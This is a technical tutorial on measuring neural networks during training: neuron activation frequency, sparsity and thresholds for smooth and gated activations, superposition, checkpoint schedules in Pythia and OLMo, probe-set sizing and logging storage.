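# Measuring neural networks as they train: activation frequency, weight distributions and sparsity

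## What can be measured inside a network while it trains

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and a few simple curved functions. What it computes depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in many small steps. At each step, an algorithm called the optimiser takes a batch of examples, works out which small change to every weight would lower the network's error on them, and applies it. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The average error is called the loss, and people training a network usually look first at a plot of the loss against the number of steps.

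The loss curve shows that the network improved, but it doesn't show where inside the network the change took place, and it can hide distinct changes entirely. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that a smooth curve is often the sum of many abrupt improvements, which happen at different times and on small parts of the data. In one test they used a model that learns to add two three-digit numbers. When they grouped the examples by the shape of their individual loss curves, the groups matched the digit positions. The skill of carrying a digit showed up only after they also split each example's loss by the direction in which the weights were moving.

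Finding where a change happened requires recording something other than the loss. The three main candidates are activations (the values the network computes as it processes a text), weights, and learned features, which a second network extracts from the activations.

### One token through one layer

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream after each layer as the sum of the old stream, the output of an attention block and the output of a feed-forward block. The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block, or MLP (for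 multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately and contains the neurons.

The block's input, x, is the token's current vector after a normalisation step has rescaled it. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, u, and a vector of output weights, v, both with as many coordinates as x. The dot product u · x is a number that is large when x points roughly along u. An activation function f turns it into the neuron's activation, h = f(u · x), and the block then adds h times v to the residual stream. Every neuron in the block does this in parallel, so the block's output is the sum of the neurons' output vectors, weighted by their activations. The baseline in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), a transformer of modest size, had 768 coordinates in its residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP.

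The choice of f decides whether "this neuron did not fire" has an exact meaning. The oldest common choice, ReLU, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. GELU multiplies the input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by the logistic function σ(z), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. Some values:

| Input | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
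|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −0.0000014 | −0.03 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

ReLU outputs exactly zero for a negative input, so the neuron adds nothing to the stream. GELU and SiLU multiply the input by Φ and σ respectively, which never reach zero, so they shrink negative inputs without cancelling them. One can therefore measure inactivity in a ReLU network by counting zeros. With GELU or SiLU, one must first choose how small an activation has to be to count as inactive, and the result depends partly on that threshold.

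### Gated blocks

Many newer models have a second set of input weights in each neuron. The block computes two dot products, g · x and u · x, applies the activation function to the first only, and multiplies the results: h = f(g · x) × (u · x). In code, the matrices that hold g, u and v are usually called the gate, up and down projections. The block is called SwiGLU when f is SiLU, GEGLU when f is GELU, and ReGLU when f is ReLU.

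Shazeer compared these variants with ungated blocks, cutting the gated blocks from 3,072 neurons to 2,048 so that their third matrix would not make the model larger. After 524,288 training steps, the held-out loss was 1.677 with plain ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU. He offered no theory to explain the improvement, attributing it "to divine benevolence". SwiGLU still spread, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families among its users. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) write that recent architectures have largely converged on the gated design, and that feed-forward (MLP) blocks account for over two-thirds of the parameters and over 80% of the arithmetic in larger models. A log of MLP neurons therefore covers the blocks responsible for most of a larger model's parameters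 and arithmetic, but leaves out attention.

Gating makes a neuron's activation harder to interpret. Suppose the gate's dot product is 2, so SiLU gives 1.76. If the other dot product is 3, the activation is 5.3 and the block adds 5.3 times v to the stream. If it is −3, the activation is −5.3 and the block subtracts the same amount. If it is 0, the neuron contributes nothing, even though the gate's value is still 1.76. Measuring f(g · x) can therefore give a different answer from measuring the full product h about whether a neuron was active on a token, so anyone who reports an activity figure for a gated model has to say which they measured.

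SiLU's small negative outputs can matter. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, note that people often treat SiLU and GELU as essentially ReLU, and report neurons for which this is clearly wrong. When g · x is slightly negative, the neuron's contribution changes sign, so a neuron that normally strengthens some direction in the stream weakens it instead. Cetin and colleagues went back to ReLU on the gate, which makes the product exactly zero wherever the gate is shut. The product can still be negative when the gate is open, so "active" in such a block has to mean nonzero rather than positive.

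### Why single neurons are worth logging

The individual numbers in a vector deserve attention because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. Rotating the coordinates loses no information about the vector, but it changes the effect of the activation function. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives 1 and 0. If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, the inputs become √2 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The neurons' axes are therefore part of the mechanism, and researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis.

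The residual stream has no comparable step. Every block takes its input from the stream through one matrix and returns its output through another. If the stream were rotated and the opposite rotation built into all those matrices, the network would compute the same function, apart from a small effect in one common form of normalisation. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the stream, such as coordinate 417, to mean anything.

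Experiments have found this difference. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that would keep a verb in agreement with its subject when all other units were fixed at their average values. Sets picked from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than sets picked from the coordinates of MLP outputs, which use the residual stream's axes. They hypothesize that the elementwise activation function causes this gap. However, the stream's coordinates are less interchangeable in trained models than the argument predicts. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a 200-million-parameter model whose stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of them reached values far outside the usual range at some point in a test batch.

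Logging individual neurons therefore makes sense inside the MLP. In the residual stream, it is safer to start with quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the vector's length, and to treat anything tied to particular coordinates as a finding that needs its own explanation.

### Features, superposition and capacity

Although neurons are meaningful axes, each neuron does not necessarily stand for one thing. The things a network represents are called features, such as a text being in French or a noun being plural. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, with the vector moving further along that direction when the feature is more strongly present. They have not settled on a definition of a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review of the field, defines features as units that cannot be broken down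 further, while *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses three working definitions without committing firmly to any.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied how a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained a very small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were dense, meaning often present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it kept more than two by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

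Simple arithmetic shows why it can work. Suppose the five directions have length one and are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. If only feature 1 is present, the reading along its own direction is 1. The readings are 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two, although those four features are absent. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then applying ReLU sets the four false readings to zero and leaves feature 1 at 0.69.

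If features 1 and 3 are present together, their vectors partly cancel, and the sum points exactly along direction 2. After the same subtraction, features 1 and 3 both read zero and feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.31. How much this error matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is present half the time, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in 81% of cases. If each is present 1% of the time, the figure is about 0.1%, so the network can represent three extra features with few such errors.

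Capacity measures this sharing as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, and an exact formula gives it from the lengths and overlaps of the directions. In the dense case, two features have a capacity of 1 and three have 0. In the even arrangement, each of the five has 2/5, so the total is 2 in both cases. The toy experiment used synthetic data and known features, so it could not show whether large language models divide their dimensions in a similar way. Elhage, Hume and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks.

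Superposition would explain why many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, but Bereska and Gavves list other explanations. The features might be perfectly orthogonal but not line up with the neurons, or the network might have spread each feature over several neurons to protect it against noise during training. A neuron's firing rate also doesn't show how many features it serves. A neuron that is active on 5% of tokens may serve one feature that occurs on 5% of them, or five independent features that each occur on 1%. The network uses its capacity very differently in these two cases, even though the firing rates look alike.

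### What each kind of record costs

Weights take the least computation to examine, because every checkpoint (the saved copy of the network at a given step) already contains them and one can study them without running the network on any text. Gerstner and Schütze classified the MLP neurons of 12 models using only the angles between each neuron's gate, input and output vectors. They found that most neurons in the early-middle layers strengthen the direction they respond to, while those in later layers tended to weaken it. Weights can show what a neuron would do if it fired, but not whether it ever fires, and a neuron with large, well-organised weights may be dead, meaning never active on any text one has tried.

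Recording activations while running a fixed sample of text, the probe set, through every checkpoint shows how often each neuron fires, on which tokens, and how many neurons fire at once. This requires no further training, but the results hold only for that sample. For example, a neuron that responds to Python code will look idle on a sample of novels.

Learned features come closest to showing what the network represents, but they take the most work to measure. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. The autoencoder needs its own training, and its reconstruction is imperfect. Arora and colleagues give the extra computation of applying such tools throughout training as one reason to prefer plain neurons. Features are also hard to follow through time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026)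 points out that autoencoders fitted to separate checkpoints number their features independently, and that even autoencoders that differ only in their random starting point learn partly different features. Feature 12 at one checkpoint therefore has no particular connection with feature 12 at the next. Both that paper and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) address this with a crosscoder, a single dictionary of features trained on several checkpoints together. Because its training needs all of those checkpoints, a crosscoder suits analysis after the fact better than watching a run live.

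### Monitoring a run and explaining a network

People keep such records to check that training is going well and to explain what the network has learned and how it has arranged it. If the number of neurons that never fire doubles overnight, an engineer will want to look at the learning rate, and does not need to know what those neurons represented. The same numbers can help explain the network, but anyone using them that way must rule out the other things that could have produced them.

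Excess kurtosis is a convenient summary of the outlier coordinates in the residual stream. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are and is zero for a Gaussian. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah first suspected that the normalisation step caused the outliers, but they still found heavy tails after replacing it with a version that treats all directions alike. They then rotated a trained model to see whether it relied on rounding errors in particular coordinates, and its loss hardly changed. When they trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers, the stream's excess kurtosis fell to almost exactly zero and performance did not suffer. By elimination, they suspected Adam, though they did not claim to have proved it. Adam, the standard optimiser, scales the update of each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored.

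Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then tested the suspicion. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser that has no preferred axes. Under Adam, the excess kurtosis rose past 100. Under gradient descent, it stayed near zero throughout, although that run needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. They call the result conclusive, which is too strong for one small model, but the difference is hard to attribute to anything but the optimiser. Someone who saw only the Adam run could easily have taken the rising kurtosis for the growth of something the model needed in order to predict text, but the other run reached the same loss without it.

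## Setting up the log: checkpoints, text sample and storage

A log needs a list of training steps to measure, a sample of text to measure them on, and a format for the results. The list of steps comes first because recovering weights that weren't saved at a step requires training again.

### Choosing the checkpoints

Networks change fastest near the start of training, so a good schedule doubles the gap between checkpoints at first and keeps it constant later. The standard example is Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI trained to help others study how such models develop. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) saved each model at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. This gave 154 checkpoints per model, 11 of them from the first 512 steps. Each step used 2,097,152 tokens, so step 1,000 comes after about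 2.1 billion tokens and step 143,000 after about 300 billion.

A log that uses only the evenly spaced checkpoints has no measurements between steps 0 and 1,000. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained five small Pythia models nine times each with different random seeds. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn gender agreement, such as choosing "herself" after a woman's name. At about the same time, they shifted abruptly towards words for men in a simple test of bias. Measurements at steps 0 and 1,000 alone would show that both changes had happened, but not which came first or how sudden they were.

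Purely logarithmic spacing would leave checkpoints too far apart later in training. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a six-layer model for a million steps. Few neurons stopped activating in the first 8,000 steps, but the number then rose steeply. Doubling from step 8,192 puts the next checkpoints at 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536, so a log could easily have only two or three points during the rise.

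Uneven spacing can distort measurements of the change from one checkpoint to the next. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this change as the angle between the directions that carry linguistic information at consecutive checkpoints. The angle grew until about step 1,000, levelled off, and fell after step 10,000. But the gaps between their early checkpoints were doubling, and a network can change more in 512 steps than in one, so some of the early rise may come from the schedule. A fairer comparison uses intervals of equal length, or of equal ratio, throughout training.

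Few studies need every checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB, and 154 copies take more than 2 TB. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used all 154 Pythia checkpoints to follow the groups of components that carry out particular tasks. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of attention, used all of them for the 14-million-parameter model and 20 for the larger ones. *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) used 18, ten of them at or before step 3,000. Van der Wal and colleagues used 27 for their tests of accuracy: every checkpoint up to step 1,000 and every tenth one from step 3,000.

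A coarse set like this is a good first pass. If a measure changes between two checkpoints, one can add the checkpoints between them. The first pass will still miss any measure that rises and falls back between two neighboring checkpoints.

### Other public checkpoints

Pythia's models are small and old by current standards. The main alternative is the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) describes a release of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models that includes every stage, checkpoint and data point. Ai2 (2026) added intermediate checkpoints for Olmo Hybrid, which replaces most of the attention with a recurrent mechanism. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 7B* explains the naming scheme (`stage1-step10000` is step 10,000 of the first stage) and includes a few lines of code that list every saved step.

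That code is worth running before planning the log, because checkpoint spacing can be irregular. In *Stage clarifications*, a question on the model hub Hugging Face, Neelectric went through the list of checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B. Most were 1,000 steps apart, but there were extra ones at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 2,150, and seven expected ones, such as step 100,000, seemed to be missing. A maintainer answered that no strict rule required 1,000-step intervals.

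For the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* provides a second run of the start of training, saved every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. It still has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000. It also doesn't exactly reproduce the official run, because large training jobs are not fully deterministic even from the same starting weights. Both series have checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so one can measure how much a neuron's activation frequency differs between two runs that should have been the same, and disregard changes smaller than that difference.

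Later stages can also break the sequence of checkpoints. The Olmo 3 7B collection includes experiments that branched off after 2 trillion tokens, before the main run finished its first stage at 5.93 trillion. In OLMo 2 7B, three runs start from the end of the first stage and train on different data, and their weights are then averaged into one model. No training step connects any of the three runs to the average, so a plot shouldn't join them with a line. Some releases offer checkpoints only by stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces checkpoints from pre-training, mid-training, long-context extension and three kinds of post-training, which is enough to compare the stages but not to draw a curve through pre-training.

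### A fixed probe set or live batches

Measuring on the current training batch takes the least extra compute, because the run already computes those activations. However, the text changes along with the network. In Olmo 3's second stage, 19% of the data is mathematics and 20% is code. Suppose mathematics made up 2% of the earlier data, and a neuron fires on 10% of mathematical tokens and 0.1% of others. Its frequency in the training batches would jump from 0.3% to 2.0% at the change of stage, even if its weights stayed the same.

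A fixed probe set removes this problem. In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) ran the same 500 validation documents, each cut to at most 2,048 tokens, through every checkpoint of OLMo 7B 0724. Any difference in measurements between two checkpoints then comes from the network, apart from small numerical errors.

Every number in the log depends on the choice of text, including its length. Probe documents of 2,048 tokens can't show what a network learns to do with contexts of 65,536 tokens, the length Olmo 3 handles after its third stage. The probe text should also be absent from the training data, or the log will partly measure memorisation. The mix of text matters for questions about capacity. In the toy models, the amount of superposition depended on how often features occurred in the training data, so frequencies measured on a probe set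 with a different mix may be a poor guide to the pressure towards superposition during training.

If the log keeps separate activation counts for each source of text, one can later compute a neuron's frequency under any mix of those sources by weighting the per-source frequencies, without running the network again. The Pile, Pythia's training data, has 22 such sources.

Biderman and colleagues also published tools that rebuild the exact batch Pythia used at each training step. One can run the batches from steps 1,000 and 100,000 through the checkpoints from both steps. Differences between the checkpoints on the same batch then come from changes in the network, while differences between the batches on the same checkpoint come from the text. Held-out text is still better for comparing checkpoints, because the later checkpoint has already trained on the earlier batch. For a new run, it makes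 sense to log measurements on live batches to catch problems and on a fixed probe set for analysis.

### How many tokens the sample needs

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) found that neurons' activation frequencies have a long tail. Neurons in that tail fire so rarely that they are easy to mistake for dead ones. If a neuron fires on each token independently with probability p, it stays silent on all N tokens in a sample with probability (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN) when p is small. For p = 0.0001 and N = 8,192, this is about 44%, so in a layer of 8,192 such neurons, about 3,600 would look dead even though they all fire occasionally.

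The same formula gives a 95% upper bound on how often a silent neuron could fire. The bound is the p at which the neuron would have had a 5% chance of never firing in the sample. Setting (1 − p)^N = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N.

| Tokens in sample | 95% upper bound after zero firings | Chance of silence if p is 1 in 10,000 | If p is 1 in 1 million | If p is 1 in 10 million |
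|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,700 | 44% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million | practically 0 | practically 0 | 14% |

The bound applies to one neuron chosen in advance. For it to hold for 196,608 neurons at once, the significance level of 0.05 must be divided by 196,608, which raises the bound to about 15/N.

Measuring how often active neurons fire also takes a large sample. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so the error in the measured frequency is about 10% for a neuron that fires 100 times in a million tokens and about 32% for one that fires 10 times. A million tokens is therefore too few to reliably detect a 20% increase in the second neuron's activity.

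All this assumes that tokens are independent, but tokens in text are not. A neuron for Python code may fire hundreds of times in one document and never in the next hundred. The 8,192 tokens in Wild and Anderson's measurements were 16 sequences of 512, taken from one device's share of the batch. If a neuron is silent in all 16 and only whole sequences are treated as independent, the upper bound is that it fires in 17% of sequences, which is much weaker than a bound of 1 in 2,700 tokens. With 500 documents, the corresponding bound is 0.6% of documents, however long they are.

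For a fixed number of tokens, more documents help more than longer ones. A million tokens could come from 512 documents of 2,048 tokens or from sixteen times as many documents of 128 tokens. But the shorter passages miss neurons that fire only after a long context, so a mixture of lengths is safer.

One can also check the sample without assuming independence by plotting how many neurons have fired at least once as documents are added. In Wild and Anderson's trained model, a single sequence activated 12.2% of the first layer's neurons on average, and the whole batch activated 13.3%. In the fifth layer, the figures were 50.7% and 86.1%. More of the same text would probably have activated few new neurons in the first layer, but the count in the fifth was still rising.

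### What to store

Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers of 8,192 neurons, or 196,608 in total. One 4-byte counter per neuron takes 786,432 bytes, and a full set for all 154 checkpoints takes 121 MB. Storing the activations themselves, at two bytes each, for a sample of 1,048,576 tokens takes 196,608 × 1,048,576 × 2 bytes, or about 412 GB, per checkpoint. All 154 would need over 63 TB.

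Counts don't show which neurons fired together, and nobody can apply a different activity threshold to them afterwards. A histogram with 64 bins per neuron allows the threshold to be changed later and takes 50 MB per checkpoint. Raw activations for 4,096 tokens take 1.6 GB and are useful for checking the code.

The program can add up what it needs as the text goes through and then discard each batch of activations:

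```
n = 0
for each layer: count, s1, s2, s3, s4 = zeros(number of neurons)

for batch in probe_set:
    run the model on batch, without gradients
    n += number of tokens in batch, excluding padding
    for each layer:
        h = activations for those tokens    # tokens × neurons
        count += sum over tokens of (|h| > threshold)
        s1 += sum over tokens of h
        s2 += sum over tokens of h^2
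        s3 += sum over tokens of h^3
        s4 += sum over tokens of h^4

add n, count, s1, s2, s3, s4 across devices

frequency = count / n
mean      = s1 / n
variance  = s2 / n - mean^2
m4        = s4/n - 4*mean*s3/n + 6*mean^2*s2/n - 3*mean^4
excess kurtosis = m4 / variance^2 - 3
```

The threshold above which a neuron counts as active is zero for ReLU but must be chosen for GELU or SiLU. Counts should be stored as integers, because adding 1 to a 4-byte floating-point number has no effect once it reaches 16,777,216, and a count over 20 million tokens can pass that. The sums of powers need 8-byte floating-point numbers. If a neuron's activations have a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 1, the variance is the difference between a mean square of 1,000,001 and a squared mean of 1,000,000, which is close to the limit of 4-byte precision.

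The program has to add counts across devices before it does any division or tests for silent neurons. Suppose 32 devices split one of Pythia's batches evenly, so that each processes 65,536 tokens. A neuron that fires once in 100,000 tokens is silent on any one device 52% of the time, but almost never on the whole batch. If the program averages the share of silent neurons from each device, the log will show about half of such neurons as dead. Some training set-ups also divide a layer's neurons among devices. In that case, the program should join the counts for different neurons into one list and add counts only from devices that processed different tokens.

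Most logging code reads h with a hook, a function that the framework runs each time just before or after a chosen part of the network runs. Monitorch, a logging library for PyTorch, installs such hooks automatically. Monitorch's *Activations* explains that the library reports an activation rate and a death rate, which is the share of neurons that stay inactive throughout a training batch. This makes it a live-batch log, with the limits described above. Its output hooks also miss any activation function that the model's code calls as a plain function instead of as a separate module. The library can instead look for neurons whose weights receive no gradient. In a transformer, it is usually simpler to hook the input of the down projection, which is h in both gated and ungated blocks.

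### The minimal record

Each checkpoint should produce one record per layer with at least these fields:

| Field | What to write | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Training step, stage and run | Separates branches and re-runs |
| Tokens seen | Total training tokens so far | 1,000 steps are 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia and between 4 and 5 billion in OLMo 2 7B |
| Learning rate | The value at that step | Activity can shift when the rate does |
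| Layer | Layer number, and the product read if the block is gated | Gate values and full products give different counts |
| Threshold | The cut-off, and whether it applies to h or its absolute value | Counts at different thresholds are not comparable |
| Probe set | A name and version that identify the exact tokens, and their number N | A count means nothing without N |
| Counts | One integer per neuron, in a fixed order | Frequencies and silent neurons follow from these |

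The learning rate is easy to leave out of the log because it isn't a measurement of the network. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) studied Pythia's weights and found that many curves changed course around step 20,000. It suggested the learning-rate schedule as a possible cause, perhaps the end of the initial warm-up, but left the question open. A reader could have checked this at once if the learning rate had been in the same table as the curves. The learning rate is also useful for comparing models. According to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo Hybrid (7B)*, Olmo Hybrid's learning rate followed a cosine curve, while Olmo 3's followed a piecewise schedule, so the two can be at different points in their decay after the same number of tokens.

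## Computing activation frequency and activation sparsity

Imagine a table with one row for each token in the probe set and one column for each neuron in a layer. A cell contains 1 if the neuron was active on that token and 0 if it wasn't. Nobody stores this table for a large model, but almost every figure about neuron activity summarises it. For T tokens and n neurons, with a(t, i) for the cell in row t and column i:

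```
frequency of neuron i = (1/T) × sum over tokens t of a(t, i)
density on token t    = (1/n) × sum over neurons i of a(t, i)
sparsity on token t   = 1 − density on token t
```

Frequency is the average of a column and density is the average of a row. Their overall means are always equal, because both are the number of ones divided by T × n, but their distributions can be completely different. Suppose every token activates 50 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, for a density of 5%. Each neuron might fire on 5% of tokens, or the same 50 neurons might fire on every token while the other 950 never fire. Mean density is the same in both cases, but in the second, deleting the 950 silent neurons would not change the layer's output on that text.

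Even when every neuron fires equally often, the number of active neurons can vary widely from token to token. If each of 1,000 neurons fires on 5% of tokens, every token might activate 50 neurons, or one token in twenty might activate all 1,000 and the rest none. Cetin and colleagues found strong variation between tokens while training sparse models: the largest number of active neurons on any token was often orders of magnitude above the average. Averaging over batches hides this variation. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured a mean sparsity of 92.73% in Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 91.76% in the least sparse of 256 batches. They call this extremely consistent. It is consistent enough for their purpose of saving memory, but an average over many tokens would be steady even if individual tokens differed widely.

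A log should therefore record the spread of frequencies across neurons and the spread of densities across tokens. Some pairs of measures are redundant. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses "lifetime sparsity", the average share of samples on which a neuron is inactive. Averaged over all neurons, this equals mean activation sparsity, so plotting both would give the same curve. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which trains sparse autoencoders, has a more useful pair: the number of latents active on each input, and the share of latents that haven't fired in the last ten million token occurrences.

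### Use per token, per sequence and per batch

Wild and Anderson measured how much of a layer a model uses per token, per sequence and per batch. Per-token use is mean density. Per-sequence use is the share of neurons that fire on at least one token of a sequence, averaged over sequences. Per-batch use is the share that fire at least once in the batch.

These levels can rank layers in different orders. In the following example, three layers of eight neurons process two sequences of four tokens. The numbers show which neurons fire on each token.

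| Layer | First sequence | Second sequence | Per token | Per sequence | Per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,2 / 1,2 / 1,2 / 1,2 | the same | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 6 / 7 / 8 | 12.5% | 50% | 100% |
| C | 1,2 / 3,4 / 5 / 6 | the same | 19% | 75% | 75% |

Layer A has the highest use per token, layer C per sequence and layer B per batch. Which layer is sparsest also depends on the level at which use is measured.

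Wild and Anderson's six-layer model shows a similar reversal. Its fifth layer used far more of its neurons per batch than the first, but fewer per token (2.6% against 4.1%). Wild and Anderson report a correlation of −0.15 between token and batch use and call it moderate. With only six layers, a correlation that small is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

Dividing per-token use by per-sequence use gives how often a neuron fires within a sequence, averaged over the neurons that fire in it at least once. On average, these neurons fire on about a third of tokens in the first layer and 5% in the fifth. The first layer uses a small group of neurons that fire often, while the fifth uses a large pool that mostly fire rarely.

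If every neuron in the fifth layer fired independently on 2.6% of tokens, practically all of them would fire at least once in 512 tokens, but the layer used only 50.7% of its neurons per sequence. Either its neurons have very unequal frequencies, or their firings cluster in particular sequences, or both. To separate these explanations, one can count how many neurons fire on 512 tokens drawn at random from many documents. Random sampling preserves each neuron's overall frequency but breaks up clusters, so a much higher count would point to clustering.

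### Summarising the frequencies

Frequencies in one layer can range from one token in a million to nearly every token. On an ordinary histogram with 20 bins, every neuron below 5% falls into the first bar. Taking the logarithm of the frequency spreads these neurons out by giving each factor of ten equal width. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, and plotting code often drops neurons that never fired in the sample without warning. They need a separate bar, labelled with the number of tokens in the sample. The histogram also has gaps at its left edge, which come from firing counts being whole numbers and not from the network.

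A histogram that pools all layers can hide differences between them. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) plotted activation frequencies for models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters on four kinds of text. The pooled distributions looked alike at every size, but the distributions for the first and last layers alone differed.

Percentiles are easier to plot over time. Wild and Anderson computed them over the neurons that fired at least once in a sequence. In the fifth layer, the median neuron fired on 0.5% of tokens and the 90th percentile was 3.7%. The mean was about 5%, higher than the 90th percentile. Their other percentiles imply that the busiest tenth of these neurons produced roughly four fifths of the group's activity, which the median alone would not show.

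Leaving out the zeros can also create false trends. If five neurons have activation frequencies of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 10% and 20%, the median is 0.1%. If the three rare ones stop activating and are excluded, the median rises to 15%, although no neuron became more active.

The Gini coefficient and entropy each summarize in one number how unequally neurons fire. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between the frequencies of two neurons, taken over all pairs and divided by twice the mean frequency. It is 0 when all neurons fire equally often and close to 1 when only one of many neurons fires. Entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each neuron's frequency divided by the sum of all frequencies. The exponential of H is an effective number of neurons, which equals m when m neurons fire equally often and the rest never fire.

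Here are four possible layers of 1,000 neurons, all with a mean density of 5%:

| Frequencies | Gini | Effective number | 25th percentile | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 5% | 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 0 |
| 50 at 100%, 950 at 0 | 0.95 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| 500 at 10%, 500 at 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 100 at 30%, 900 at 2.2% | 0.50 | 472 | 2.2% | 0 |

The last two layers have the same Gini coefficient and nearly the same effective number, but half the neurons are silent in one and none in the other. Neither measure depends on the overall level of activity, so halving every frequency would leave both unchanged. It therefore makes sense to report them with mean density and the number of silent neurons.

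Entropy can also refer to how unpredictable each neuron's on-off state is. If a neuron fires on 5% of tokens, its on-off state carries at most 0.286 bits per token, so the states of 1,000 such neurons carry at most 286 bits. The state of a neuron that always or never fires carries no information, although an active neuron's value can still vary. The layer with 50 permanently active neurons therefore has no information in its pattern of activity.

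Summary statistics of activation frequency don't show which neurons have which frequencies. If two neurons swapped frequencies between checkpoints, every number in the table would stay the same. Comparing each neuron's frequency across checkpoints, for example with a rank correlation, would reveal the swap.

### Choosing a cut-off for smooth and gated units

All these formulas assume that each cell of the table is clearly 0 or 1, which is true for ReLU but not for GELU or SiLU. In a comparison of 1.5-billion-parameter models, *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that 94.8% of values were exactly zero after ReLU, while almost none were after SiLU.

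Suppose that ten neurons in a SwiGLU block have activations h of 4, −2, 1, 0.5, −0.25, −0.2, 0.1, 0.05, −0.02 and 0.01 on one token. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their output vectors have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. The sparsity of these ten values can be anything from 0% to 80%:

| Rule for calling a neuron inactive | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| Activation is exactly zero | 0% |
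| Absolute value below 0.03 | 20% |
| Outside the smallest set that holds 95% of the total absolute value | 50% |
| Absolute value below 0.3 | 60% |
| Among the smallest values that one can drop with at most 20% error in the block's output | 70% |
| Absolute value below 30% of the largest | 80% |

A fixed cut-off is the simplest rule. *TuneAhead* (2026), which predicts how well fine-tuning will work, uses the share of activations whose absolute value is below a constant, averaged over training steps. Without the absolute value, a cut-off of 0.03 would count the −2 as inactive, even though it is the second-largest contribution in the example.

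A fixed cut-off is flawed because the scale of activations is partly arbitrary. Doubling every neuron's up-projection weights u and halving its output weights v doubles every h but leaves the block's function unchanged. Under the 0.3 rule, this change lowers sparsity in the example from 60% to 40%. Weights change scale during training, so a fixed cut-off can produce a trend in sparsity even when the neurons' contributions to the residual stream haven't changed.

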